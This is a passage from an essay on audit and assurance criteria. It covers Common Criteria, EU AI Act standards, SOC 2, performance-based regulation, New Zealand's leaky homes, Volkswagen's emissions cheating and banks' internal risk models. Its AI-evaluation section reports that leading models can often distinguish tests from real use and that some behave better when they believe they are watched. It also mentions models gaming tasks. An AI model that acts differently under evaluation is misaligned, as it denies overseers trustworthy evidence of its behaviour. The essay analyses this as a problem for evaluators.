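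The evaluation assurance level (EAL) runs from EAL1, the cheapest and most basic, to EAL7, the most intense, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. At higher levels the vendor must supply more evidence for the laboratory to analyse. The level therefore measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, and readers have to consult the security target to learn what the laboratory was checking for.

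Suppose one firewall vendor claims only that its product records every administrator login, and the product reaches EAL4. A rival claims that its product blocks a long list of network attacks, and that product reaches EAL2. A buyer who compares only the EAL ratings will choose the first firewall, and can be very confident that it records those logins but has no assurance that it blocks attacks. The IAASB requires suitable criteria even when the level of assurance is lower, and this example shows that a higher level does not make up for an unsuitable criterion.

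According to *EAL Certification is Dead* by Forum Systems, itself a vendor, vendors typically drew a narrow boundary around the product to speed up the evaluation, then advertised the assurance level without mentioning the boundary. GovLoop also noted that product literature gave EAL numbers but seldom the properties the laboratory had tested.

*Data Protection and Security*, teaching material on the OpenCourseWare site of METU, a Turkish university, uses the EAL4 rating of Windows 2000 as a case study. The laboratory evaluated Windows, with a service pack and one patch, against a set of requirements called the Controlled Access Protection Profile, plus some enhancements. The profile is meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for inadvertent or casual attempts to break in, but any computer on the open internet faces hostile and determined attackers. When later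 versions of Windows passed against the same profile, the TaoSecurity blog post *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) relayed the explanation that EAL4 gives more confidence than EAL2 that a product performs as advertised, but not necessarily more security.

The core of the test for Windows came from the Information Systems Security Organization's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999), not from Microsoft, and other vendors could use it too. The profile made Windows comparable with any other system that conformed to it, but did not require any of them to withstand a determined attacker. Shared requirements can therefore make products comparable while the claims being tested remain modest.

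### The American move to common profiles

Route Fifty's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006) reports that the GAO criticised NIAP that year for having no metrics or evidence that evaluation made products more secure. According to Forum Systems, NIAP turned away from assurance levels in October 2009, and Black Box reports that from 2013 NIAP no longer accepted evaluations based on them.

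NIAP now relies on protection profiles, which set out the security requirements for a type of product, such as firewalls, without reference to any one vendor's design. Profiles had existed from early on, as the Windows case shows, but vendors could depart from them. NIAP therefore insists on "exact conformance". CCDB's *CC and CEM addenda* (2021), which NIAP edited for the board that develops the scheme, sets out the rules. Under the older kinds of conformance, a vendor could add to or change a profile's requirements in its own security target. Exact conformance limits the vendor to requirements that the profile's authors have chosen and agreed.

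Vendors may not change the requirements or add their own. Additions are banned because they have no agreed test, so two laboratories might examine the same one differently, and because they let vendors pad the certificate with claims that buyers cannot compare. The ban applies even though an extra safeguard is unlikely to make a product worse.

Because products of the same type differ, the CCDB text gives vendors some choice, but only among options that someone else has written. Some optional requirements are left to the vendor, while others become compulsory if the product has the function in question. Further requirements depend on an earlier choice. For example, if a vendor selects a particular method of encrypting traffic, the profile can impose requirements on how the product uses that method.

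Buyers gained a certificate they could use without reading the vendor's security target line by line. They look for the profile that matches their need, and every product certified against it has met the same core requirements. Black Box says that comparing products was very difficult before the change. The company sells hardware and is not a neutral source, but the gain in comparability follows from the rules and does not depend on its account. Comparable certificates do not show whether the products also became harder to attack, which is what the GAO had asked in 2006.

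The change also had drawbacks, including less depth of examination. *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*, by the consultancy Corsec, explains that NIAP began to set the assurance work separately for each type of product, partly because evaluations at the higher levels took so much time and money. Corsec defends the results as different but not less secure. Under exact conformance, a vendor that wants a laboratory to examine its product more deeply than the profile requires can no longer have the extra work recorded.

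A vendor that protects against a threat missing from the profile has a similar problem, because the certificate may cover only the profile's requirements. Exact conformance therefore sets a maximum as well as a minimum on what a firm can show. If a new type of product fits no profile, its vendor has to wait until someone writes one, however secure the product is, and so does a government buyer who insists on certified products.

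The GAO found that evaluations under the old system already took so long that agencies often could not find the products they needed on the certified list, and sometimes found only older versions, according to LinuxSecurity's *GAO: Security Accreditation Program a Tough Sell*. Common profiles can shorten each evaluation because the laboratory knows in advance what to test, but writing and revising the profile also takes time. NIAP (2023) lists six versions of its profile for application software between October 2014 and June 2023. Two came out within three weeks of each other, while almost three years passed between the 2016 and 2019 versions.

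### Verifiable standards for the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to meet requirements on risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and other matters. Technical standards are meant to spell out how developers can meet these requirements. If the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, anyone who complies with it is presumed to have met the law, and the authorities have to prove otherwise, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. If a standard is so vague that almost any conduct satisfies it, almost any developer can claim this presumption.

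*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, argues that standards should state precisely the processes, techniques and methods that make a system trustworthy, so that someone can verify them. It says that a document of guidance and recommendations cannot support the presumption of conformity at all, and that a long list of abstract or open-ended requirements would be highly counterproductive. According to Whittaker, in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act – an overview*, the brief dates from 24 October 2024 and gives its authors' views, not necessarily the Commission's.

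The Joint Research Centre also objects that the existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. For example, an employer's software might wrongly reject one good applicant in five. If plenty of others apply, the employer still fills every post and may reasonably rate the risk to its own objectives as low, even though the rejected applicants bear nearly all the harm. An auditor who checks that risk assessment against the employer's objectives could find it thorough, well documented and correct.

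This is the main criticism of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The European Commission holds that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, so it asked for a new European standard, EN 18286. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, while EN 18286, then still a draft, manages risk to people outside it. The European standards bodies adopted EN 18286 in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

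However, EN 18286 is still a management system standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes it as turning legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes. The employer in the example would now have to include harm to the rejected applicants among its risks, which is an improvement. But an auditor would still check a process criterion, and the developer would still choose most of the controls.

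The Joint Research Centre accepts that standards need not name a specific treatment for every risk. It also doubts that they can prescribe human oversight measures, accuracy thresholds or a full catalogue of robustness techniques for every kind of AI system. It does think they could require every system's logs to contain a minimum set of items, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. For other measures, it wants standards to specify how a developer selects and tests them, and what evidence the developer must produce to show that they work. A draft standard on risk management goes some way towards this. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft sets out methods for determining whether the design of a given set of measures is sufficient to bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

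So the brief supports the defenders of lists more on verification than on comparison. Two developers could follow the same prescribed method for choosing an accuracy threshold, arrive at 90 and 97 per cent, and both comply. Galisai (2026) would close this gap with a second layer of sector profiles. General standards would set the process and the form of the evidence, and each sector's profile would set the thresholds, much as NIAP does for each type of product. The Joint Research Centre is more reserved. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) interprets the Centre's position as favouring a small number of general requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. With fewer profiles, there is less to write and less waiting, but buyers also have fewer certificates they can compare.

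### SOC 2 as a report and as a badge

SOC 2, the accountants' report in which firms choose their own controls, attracts the same complaint about comparison. It was meant to fix the same problem in SAS 70, a framework the AICPA issued in 1992 for reporting on service companies' controls that could affect their customers' financial statements. SAS 70 prescribed no criteria for the controls, and the auditor looked only at those the company put forward. Companies nevertheless came to advertise themselves as "SAS 70 certified" for security. According to Zeltser's *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, the research firm Gartner called this misuse "deceptive and harmful".

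SOC 2 brought in common criteria, but Zeltser, a security executive, thinks the old habits have returned. The company still decides which systems the report covers and picks the auditor. It has an incentive to leave out its weakest processes and to time the audit period to miss a bad stretch. Auditors who work fast and keep clients happy get repeat business. Zeltser knows of no firm that has been disciplined for a lax examination.

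HITRUST's *The Assurance Gap* puts figures on the complaint. HITRUST sells a certification with a fixed set of requirements, so it profits if buyers lose faith in SOC 2. It examined 103 SOC 2 reports from 37 audit firms and looked for five controls that its own certification always requires:

| Control | Share of reports that include it |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor login for remote access | 77% |
| Multi-factor login for privileged accounts | 30% |
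| Specific training or simulations on phishing | 7% |
| Filtering of suspicious email | 5% |
| Backups kept offline or unalterable | 0% |

All 103 reports had a clean opinion, so a reader could not have told the companies apart by their opinions alone. Yet 40 per cent of the reports recorded at least one exception, meaning a test in which a control had not worked as described. Four-fifths of the companies relied on outside service providers such as cloud hosts, and all of those companies left the providers' controls out of the examination.

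The figures on controls need more care, because HITRUST chose the five controls and decided what counted as having them. Most of the reports did include general security training, for example, and some of that training may well cover phishing. HITRUST also acknowledges that a control missing from the report may still exist at the company. The figures do show that none of these reports covered offline backups, so a client who wanted to know whether its supplier could recover from ransomware would have had to ask about them.

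Part of HITRUST's case rests on its central review of assessments, which has little to do with prescribing controls. HITRUST reviews every assessment before it issues a certificate. Nobody outside the audit firm reviews a SOC 2 report before the firm issues it. Another accounting firm checks a sample of the audit firm's work, usually every three years, and the firm under review may choose its reviewer. The AICPA could in principle review every report centrally and still let companies choose their controls. A fixed list of controls would also not stop an auditor from signing reports without testing anything, as some people alleged certain SOC 2 auditors had done in early 2026. HITRUST takes no position on whether the allegations are true.

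The usual reply is that a SOC 2 report is meant to be read, not used as a badge. HITRUST itself concedes that the AICPA designed these reports to help customers and business partners assess the risks of outsourcing. A report describes the system, the controls, each test and each exception, for readers with the time and expertise to go through them. Such readers learn more from it than from any certificate, because they see how the supplier works and can ask about whatever worries them. On this view, a client who merely records that a supplier has a SOC 2 report is misusing a good document, and a list of compulsory controls would only encourage that misuse.

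That reply is fair to the accountants, who can't be responsible for every lazy reader, but it is less useful to the people who depend on the audit. The retailer with 300 suppliers doesn't have time to study 300 reports. The payroll company's clients may have an expert who can read its report, but the employees whose salaries are at stake don't. Past misuse of audit reports and ratings also weakens the reply. Zeltser recalls Chris Schellman, who had led more than 500 SAS 70 audits, saying that the industry was using that framework for something it was never built for. Buyers then did the same with SOC 2, and buyers of firewalls did it with EAL numbers. After three such cases, a standard-setter should probably expect most readers to treat a clean report as a badge, and make sure that the badge stands for something definite.

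### What the authors of a list did not foresee

Defenders of prescribed lists of controls concede that a list covers only what its authors foresaw. HITRUST claims that its full set of requirements covers every technique a firm can do anything about in MITRE ATT&CK, a well-known public catalogue of cyberattacks. By its count, the SOC 2 criteria cover 67 per cent. Neither figure includes uncatalogued attacks. HITRUST accepts that threats change quickly and regularly reviews its requirements against recent breaches, but those reviews can draw only on attacks that have already succeeded.

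Prescribed controls also affect spending, because a firm with a fixed security budget will spend it first on what the assessor will check. If the list of controls doesn't cover the firm's worst risk, the firm can end up less protected than if it had used its own judgement, and still receive a clean report.

Defenders of a prescribed list can answer that anyone can read it and notice what is missing, and that one amendment then fixes the omission at every firm. Omissions in self-selected controls are scattered across hundreds of reports, most of which outsiders never see. Until the list is amended, though, every firm that does only what the list requires has the same weakness, and an attacker who discovers it at one firm can try to exploit it at the others.

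## The case for testing the result itself, and whether it can be observed in time

Some critics of auditing would rather test the product or the outcome than the controls. They think an auditor can spend weeks examining a firm's controls and learn little about whether its customers or neighbours are safe. Their objection applies to both outcome-based and prescriptive standards, which differ on who chooses the controls but still have the auditor examine them.

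### Auditing what leaves a record

The best-known form of this complaint comes from Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics. By the 1990s, as politicians demanded more accountability, auditing in Britain had spread well beyond company accounts to institutions such as hospitals and universities. In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argued that these demands were hard to reconcile with what auditors can do.

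An auditor who spends a few weeks in a hospital, for example, can't tell whether the doctors treat their patients well. But the hospital probably has a system for checking its own quality, which produces policies, minutes and signatures that the auditor can examine. So the auditor checks the system that is supposed to control the treatment instead of the treatment itself. Managers notice what auditors look at, so they build more such systems and describe more of the hospital's work in a form that auditors can check. The public then mistakes the auditor's opinion on the system of control for an opinion on the treatment.

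At the payroll company, the auditor finds four signed access reviews, but nobody tries to log in with the account of an employee who left in March. The attempt would take ten minutes and would show whether the account still works, which is what the clients want to know.

Process criteria are the most exposed to this criticism, since they require only the system. A list of required controls is slightly less exposed, because a 12-character password minimum, for example, is at least a setting on the server. Under an outcome-based criterion, the exposure depends on what the auditor does. An auditor who reads an oil operator's argument about its refuge and checks off each reference is still auditing documents. To audit more than that, he could attend a night drill in bad weather.

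Power describes a tendency but does not show how often a clean audit hides a bad result. He also later took a milder view, arguing in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021) that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may even add value. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), he presents the 2021 paper's model, which centres on the audit trail, as an answer to the book's critics.

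Controls are also worth examining because a working control is often better evidence about next month, even though a test of the result is better evidence about today. A failed login to a leaver's account shows that the company had closed that account by the day of the test. If the company also has a reliable routine for closing accounts, it will probably close the next leaver's account too.

### Measuring performance and predicting it

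If the auditor can observe the end state, nobody has to judge whether the controls are sufficient, and it no longer matters much who chose them. Some AI standards, such as AIUC-1, already combine technical tests of the product with a review of controls.

Outcome-based standards also require somebody to be able to state the result, and preferably measure it before anyone gets hurt, whether an auditor tests the result or judges the controls against it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) examines when results can be stated and measured in this way. The article summarises a workshop in Washington where officials from a dozen American agencies discussed the subject with academics. It uses "performance standard" to mean an outcome-based criterion in a regulation.

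A required result can be hard to state in a form that an inspector can check. A rule can require a railway to keep trackside plants from becoming a fire hazard, or to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can check the second version with a tape measure, but it prevents fires only if three feet is far enough. The person who writes the rule, rather than the inspector, must then judge how distance affects the risk of fire. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same difficulty with pollution limits, because regulators sometimes poorly understand how a given level of emissions affects health.

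They also distinguish performance that can be measured from performance that has to be predicted. An instrument in a factory chimney can measure emissions continuously, so a regulator knows within hours if they exceed the limit. No instrument can measure how well a nuclear plant prevents meltdowns, so the operator has to model the plant, and the model can include only some of the ways it might fail. Models of building fires need assumptions about how people react to an alarm, and someone has to decide what temperature counts as survivable.

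One participant worried that such models allow firms a "legitimate self-delusion". Without lying, a firm's engineers can choose assumptions and read the data in a way that makes their design look safe, even when a disinterested reviewer would have seen the problem. As the models grow more complex, fewer outsiders can follow them, and the regulator may accept the firm's analysis too readily. The predicted result is then open to the same objection as the safety cases that Leveson criticised.

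A list of controls doesn't remove this uncertainty. Some participants called prescriptive rules a fig leaf, because the people who write them may never have examined what level of safety they produce. Coglianese and colleagues suggest that prescribing the design may be preferable where a failure would be very damaging and a known technology works well, but many new hazards don't meet those conditions. Regulators can also combine a prescribed design with a required result. The American railway regulator requires passenger cars to have sections that absorb the energy of a crash, and sets how much of the impact they must absorb in crash tests.

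Several participants thought performance standards were probably preferable to prescribed designs in the vast majority of situations, but they and others recognised that there was little empirical evidence for this. Coglianese and colleagues searched the literature and asked colleagues around the world, but found no systematic study comparing the effects of performance standards with those of other kinds of regulation.

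### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A decade earlier, New Zealand had replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code, which came into force on 1 January 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the purpose was to make the sector more innovative and efficient.

Builders did innovate. Buyers wanted Mediterranean-looking houses, with flat plaster walls, parapets and no eaves. Under the plaster, many builders fixed continuous panels over a frame of untreated timber, with no drainage gap behind the panels. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012) explain in *Weathertight buildings* that the industry made these changes at different times and for different reasons. Each change removed a defence that had kept ordinary houses sound. Eaves keep rain off a wall, a gap lets water drain out, and treated timber resists rot if it gets wet. A house that lacked all three could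 rot from a single leaky joint.

A PricewaterhouseCoopers report for the government estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. RNZ's *Leaky homes report reveals problem is bigger* (2009) gives the report's central figures as about 42,000 homes and NZ$11.3 billion in repairs, in 2008 dollars. That is roughly NZ$270,000 a home.

The code's intended result was easy to state: a house should keep the rain out and stay sound for decades. But an inspector who signs off a new house can see only that it is dry now. Water that gets behind the panels takes years to rot the frame, and the rot is out of sight. According to Zuccollo and Hensen, even when damage appeared, a builder would probably have thought that a part needed replacing, not that the whole building method was at fault. The official inquiry began in February 2002, nine years after the code took effect, and the PricewaterhouseCoopers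 estimate came out almost eight years after that.

By then it was also too late for many owners to recover their money. Builders and architects shared liability with the local authorities that had approved the houses, but many of the building and architecture companies no longer existed, so the authorities bore most of the cost. The NZ Herald reported that owners had repaired only about 3,500 leaky homes by the end of 2009, and that around 9,000 had already passed the ten-year limit on legal liability.

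Peter May, an American political scientist, sees accountability as the central weakness. His *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (2007) compares building, food and nuclear safety, and finds that regimes which regulate systems or results can leave gaps in who answers for what. He thinks these gaps can weaken regulation and allow subtle forms of capture by industry. New Zealand's leaky buildings fit this account well. The official inquiry heard that nobody took overall responsibility for a project any more and that a large site could have more than 50 subcontractors. It called the outcome a "collective system failure" (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002, *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*).

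Hunn and colleagues also noticed that companies building a hundred or more houses a year to tried and tested designs generally did not have the leaks. These companies worked under the same code as everyone else, so the code alone did not cause the problem. Unlike the others, they used designs from which houses had already been built and exposed to rain for years, which was an unplanned test of the result. The inquiry therefore recommended keeping the performance-based system but adding more prescriptive model solutions for keeping water out. In 2004 Parliament replaced the regime with one that Mumford (2010), in *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, describes as still performance-based but more conservative.

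Some people dispute that the 1993 code was a mistake. Zuccollo and Hensen report a rough calculation by Layton, who estimated a net cost of about $1.4 billion in 1991 terms, which productivity gains of 1.8 per cent a year would have offset. The country as a whole may therefore have benefited. But assurance is meant for people like a family who bought a house because an inspector had approved it, and a national gain is little comfort to them.

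Mumford proposes that regulators treat a new rule as an experiment. They might allow a thousand houses of a new design and watch them before allowing more. Zuccollo and Hensen like the idea but doubt that it would work for houses. If a design takes ten years to fail, the trial must last at least ten years, and nobody else may build it during that time.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Exhaust fumes have none of these problems, because an instrument can measure nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants that damage the lungs, in grams per mile while the engine is running. American regulators had set a limit of 0.07 grams a mile for ordinary cars, and Volkswagen's diesels met it when testers ran them on rollers in a laboratory.

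In 2013 and 2014, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in the boots of two Volkswagens and drove them on ordinary roads. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and the other five to 20 times. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected the official test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. It had sold such cars in America since the 2009 model year, so the official test had failed to detect the excess emissions for about six years.

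The test was good by the standards auditors apply to criteria. Every laboratory ran the same sequence of speeds, so any two would get nearly the same reading, and buyers could compare cars. The fixed sequence also made the test easy to recognise, because no driver on a real road holds the wheel still and follows a published schedule to the second. Varying the test makes it harder to game, but it also makes the results harder to compare. The European Union has accepted some loss of comparability, and since 2017 it has required new models to pass a road test as well as the laboratory test.

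So Power's criticism can apply to tests of the result too. He wrote that organisations make their performance auditable, as well as their controls. The laboratory reading was used as an auditable measure of clean air, and the company's engineers worked on improving the reading rather than the air.

### How many clean trials a rare harm requires

Volkswagen's emissions could at least be measured on every trip. If a harm happens once in thousands or millions of uses, even a test that no one has rigged will usually find nothing, and the tester has to work out how much evidence of safety that result provides.

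Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction *p* of its uses, and a tester runs *n* independent trials. The chance that no harm occurs in any of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is high, a clean run is unlikely, so a clean run is evidence that *p* is low. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who has seen no harm in *n* trials can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

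If 1,000 trials produce no harm, a tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true rate of harm is below about 0.3 per cent. The rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show it. If people use the system a million times a day, a rate just under 0.3 per cent means almost 3,000 harms a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without harm.

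Testers can perhaps run three million trials of a piece of software, but not of an oil platform. Suppose the public will accept at most one major fire per 10,000 years of operation on each platform. Showing from experience alone that platforms meet this standard would take 30,000 platform-years without a major fire. Britain had 217 offshore installations at the time of Piper Alpha, so collecting that record would have taken about 138 years with all of them operating.

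The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A thousand rewordings of one question may count as only a few independent trials, because a system that handles one wording well tends to handle the others. If the system behaves differently under test, the bound holds only for tests. A thousand runs on the rollers would have shown with high confidence that a Volkswagen seldom exceeded the emissions limit there, but not how often it did so on the road.

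Testers can learn more from fewer trials by looking for failures, as a hired hacker does, instead of sampling at random. A failure found this way proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds nothing can't be converted into a failure rate. Testers can also test the parts separately. If a harm requires two safeguards to fail together, 300 clean trials of each put an upper bound of 1 per cent on each safeguard's failure rate. If the two fail independently, the bound for both failing together is 0.01 per cent, which would have taken 30,000 trials to show directly. However, the tester can be only about 90 per cent confident that both 1 per cent bounds hold, and safeguards often share a weakness. For example, a fire that cuts the power may stop both the alarm and the pumps.

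Regulators can also watch for events that are more frequent than the harm and tend to precede it. Coglianese and colleagues give the example of how often a nuclear plant shuts down in a year. A shutdown isn't dangerous in itself, but frequent shutdowns suggest that the plant has problems. One agency uses such indicators to calculate a risk level for each firm, and asks any firm rated "risky" twice in a row to propose corrections. This gives the regulator time to act if the indicator rises before accidents, but a regulator can hardly confirm that it does when accidents almost never happen.

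### How far AI test results carry

AI developers and outside evaluators rely heavily on tests of the result, in which they give a model questions or scenarios and analyse what it does. Some tests measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others look for unwanted behaviour, such as lying. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies signed a voluntary pledge that included work with outside auditors or evaluators. Afterwards, NPR asked people in the field how much the tests can show, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

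Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, said it was very hard to learn much from the results about how a model behaves outside the settings in which evaluators test it. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, thinks the problem is getting worse. A chatbot that answers questions is already hard to assess, and once developers connect a model to tools or to other models, many more things can vary and change the outcome. In an audit, this is a problem of scope, because the evaluator tested one version of a model with certain tools and permissions, and the customer may use it with different ones.

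A clean result also means different things in tests of ability and tests of unwanted behaviour. A model that breaks into a test server can hack, but one that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools or too little time. A model may recognise a test for unwanted behaviour and act differently, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Recent papers find that leading models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, with accuracy well above chance, and that some behave better when they believe they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

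This is harder to investigate than the Volkswagen case, where engineers had written the software and investigators could eventually find it and read what it did. A model can learn during training to tell tests from ordinary use, without anyone intending it, and there is no separate piece of code to find. Evaluators can make their tests look more like real use, or study records of real use, but each new generation of models may be better at noticing what is still artificial about the tests.

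The tests are still useful. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems game a task, they are not pursuing some very long-term goal beyond it. That is a substantial finding, and an auditor could hardly have reached it from a developer's policies and minutes. But it covers only current systems, so somebody will have to establish it again for the next ones.

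Many of the weaknesses in these evaluations come from the conditions evaluators work under, not from the science. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its public release. It got four, and narrowed its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another evaluator, said that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, attributed this to companies' bargaining power, since they can almost dictate their terms and no law requires them to admit evaluators.

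An auditor who relies on such a test should at least report how long it lasted and what the evaluators left out. Otherwise, a reader may mistake four days of work on part of a question for a full answer.

### What would settle it for a given requirement

People could settle much of this argument one requirement at a time by having two testers independently check the same product against the requirement. If the wording states a result, the testers should agree. They would easily agree on the three-foot rule for railways. They would probably disagree on "fair" or "safe", and their disagreements would show which words need a number.

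To find out whether the test measures what happens in use, someone has to compare the two. For Volkswagen, that took only two cars and some portable equipment. For the payroll company, a client could ask for an unannounced attempt to log in with a few former employees' accounts and compare the outcome with the last audit report. For an AI model, evaluators could compare its conduct in tests with a sample of its real work that they, not the developer, chose. A large gap would make the test result poor evidence, however often the product passes. If the gap were small, that would be reassuring mainly about common failures, since a sample of real work will seldom contain rare ones.

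Once somebody has decided what rate of harm is tolerable, dividing three by that rate gives the number of clean trials needed. If that number is 3,000 and each trial costs a few pence, there is little excuse for auditing paperwork instead. If reaching it would take 138 years of data from the whole North Sea, the result can't be the audit criterion, and the auditor has to judge the controls or rely on warning signs.

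The remaining problem is delay, which caused most of the damage in New Zealand. A failure has to show while someone can still prevent the harm or pay for it. A chimney monitor easily meets this condition, but a new kind of wall does so only if the builder can accelerate weathering in a laboratory and show that the rot it produces resembles rot in real buildings.

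## What firms do when they may choose their own controls

The assurance an audit of self-selected controls can give depends heavily on how firms choose them. Critics expect firms to choose the cheapest controls, while supporters expect them to choose controls that suit their own risks. Researchers have tested both expectations, most thoroughly in banking.

### Four ways to choose weakly

Suppose the payroll company wants a clean report for as little money as possible. It has at least four ways to get one:

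- Narrow scope: it leaves its oldest server out of the audit, much as firewall vendors drew narrow boundaries in their own security targets.
- A weak control: it reviews who has access to salary data once a year instead of every month.
- A lenient measure of success: it counts a review as complete once a manager has signed it, whether or not anyone closed an account.
- A risk assessment that finds little to control: it rates theft by former employees as very unlikely, so that even a yearly review looks generous.

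A firm can do any of these without lying, and some are easier to spot than others. A reader who knows about the old server can see that the report omits it, and can see that a yearly review is infrequent. The measure of success may be easy to miss because it is inside a definition. A low risk rating is probably the hardest to challenge, because the controls follow sensibly from it and the people who wrote it may believe it.

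It is also hard to count how often firms do these things, because a researcher would need to know what an honest firm in the same position would have chosen, and usually there is no such firm for comparison. Banks are an exception. Several banks often lend to the same company, each estimates how likely the company is to default, and a year later it is known whether it did.

### How banks came to calculate their own capital

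A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from its owners. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, so regulators require a minimum. Owners usually want to put in less than regulators would like, partly because the state tends to rescue banks that fail.

The Basel I rules, agreed internationally in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups, each with a fixed risk weight. An ordinary company loan had a weight of 100 per cent. With a capital requirement of 8 per cent, a bank that lent a company €10 million without collateral needed €800,000 of capital, however sound the company was. This encouraged banks to pick the riskier loans within a group, since those paid more interest for the same capital.

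Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. The main input is the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A formula turns the bank's estimate into a risk weight, so a lower estimate means the bank must hold less capital. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that banks had to show they had used a model internally for at least three years, get the supervisor's approval, and validate the model every year.

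In banking, the control is capital, and a bank's own risk assessment determines how much it needs. Banking is therefore mainly a test of whether a firm will assess its risk as low when that reduces the controls it needs. It is a fairly demanding test, because these supervisors had more power over the banks than an accountant has over a client who commissions a SOC 2 report.

Under the formula, a small cut to an estimate saves the most capital when the estimate is already low. In an earlier draft, Behn and colleagues (2015) calculate that cutting an estimate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent lowers the risk weight by about 30 percentage points. On a €10 million loan, that saves about €240,000 of capital. Cutting an estimate from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent lowers the weight by 8 points and saves about €64,000.

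### German banks and the loans that counted

Behn and colleagues followed German banks' lending to companies from 2008 to 2012, using the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data applied to use their own models, but those 45 were large and made about half the loans.

The supervisor approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank had some loans whose capital depended on its own estimates and others still under the fixed weights. It reported estimates for both. Some companies had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each system. Both banks were estimating how likely the same company was to default within a year, so their estimates should have been about the same.

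For the same company in the same year, Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of the probability of default were 22 to 29 per cent lower when those estimates determined the bank's capital. Correcting the median estimate of 0.38 per cent for this difference would raise the capital required on an unsecured loan from 5.19 per cent of the loan to between 5.85 and 6.09 per cent.

The estimates were also lower than the actual default rates. On loans where the estimate determined capital, banks predicted on average that 1.8 per cent of borrowers would default within a year, but between 2.1 and 3.0 per cent did, depending on the year. On the other loans, the same 45 banks predicted 2.6 per cent and between 1.9 and 2.6 per cent defaulted, so their estimates were adequate or slightly cautious when capital did not depend on them. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, because the banks' approved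 models were, if anything, better at distinguishing good borrowers from bad ones.

Behn and colleagues then divided the loans under banks' own models into four equal groups by estimated risk, and calculated how much capital each group would have needed if the banks had predicted defaults correctly:

| Bank's estimate of default within a year | Actual defaults as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
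|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The errors were largest among the loans that the banks called safest, where a low estimate saved the most capital. Across all four groups, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76 per cent more than the rules required for the unsecured part of these loans. Its authors call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, but the shortfall would matter unless the figure were wrong by a very large factor.

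### Whether the banks knew

Behn and colleagues think the banks knew that the loans under their own models were riskier than reported. Their best evidence is that these loans had lower reported risk but higher interest rates, averaging 8.8 per cent against 7.9 per cent on the others. A bank that charges more for a loan presumably thinks it is riskier. But the rates are estimates, worked out from repayments and company accounts for a small part of the sample, and banks may charge more for other reasons, such as weak competition.

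Banks may also underestimate defaults without meaning to mislead the supervisor. If several banks bid for a loan, the one whose model is most optimistic about the borrower will tend to offer the best terms and win, so its book will fill up with borrowers it has overrated. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out. They found that banks did not lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. But banks underestimated defaults on loans made in the year after the reform by 0.8 to 1 percentage point more than on loans made in the year before. Optimistic bidding would produce that pattern, and so would loan officers who leave out bad news that is hard to document.

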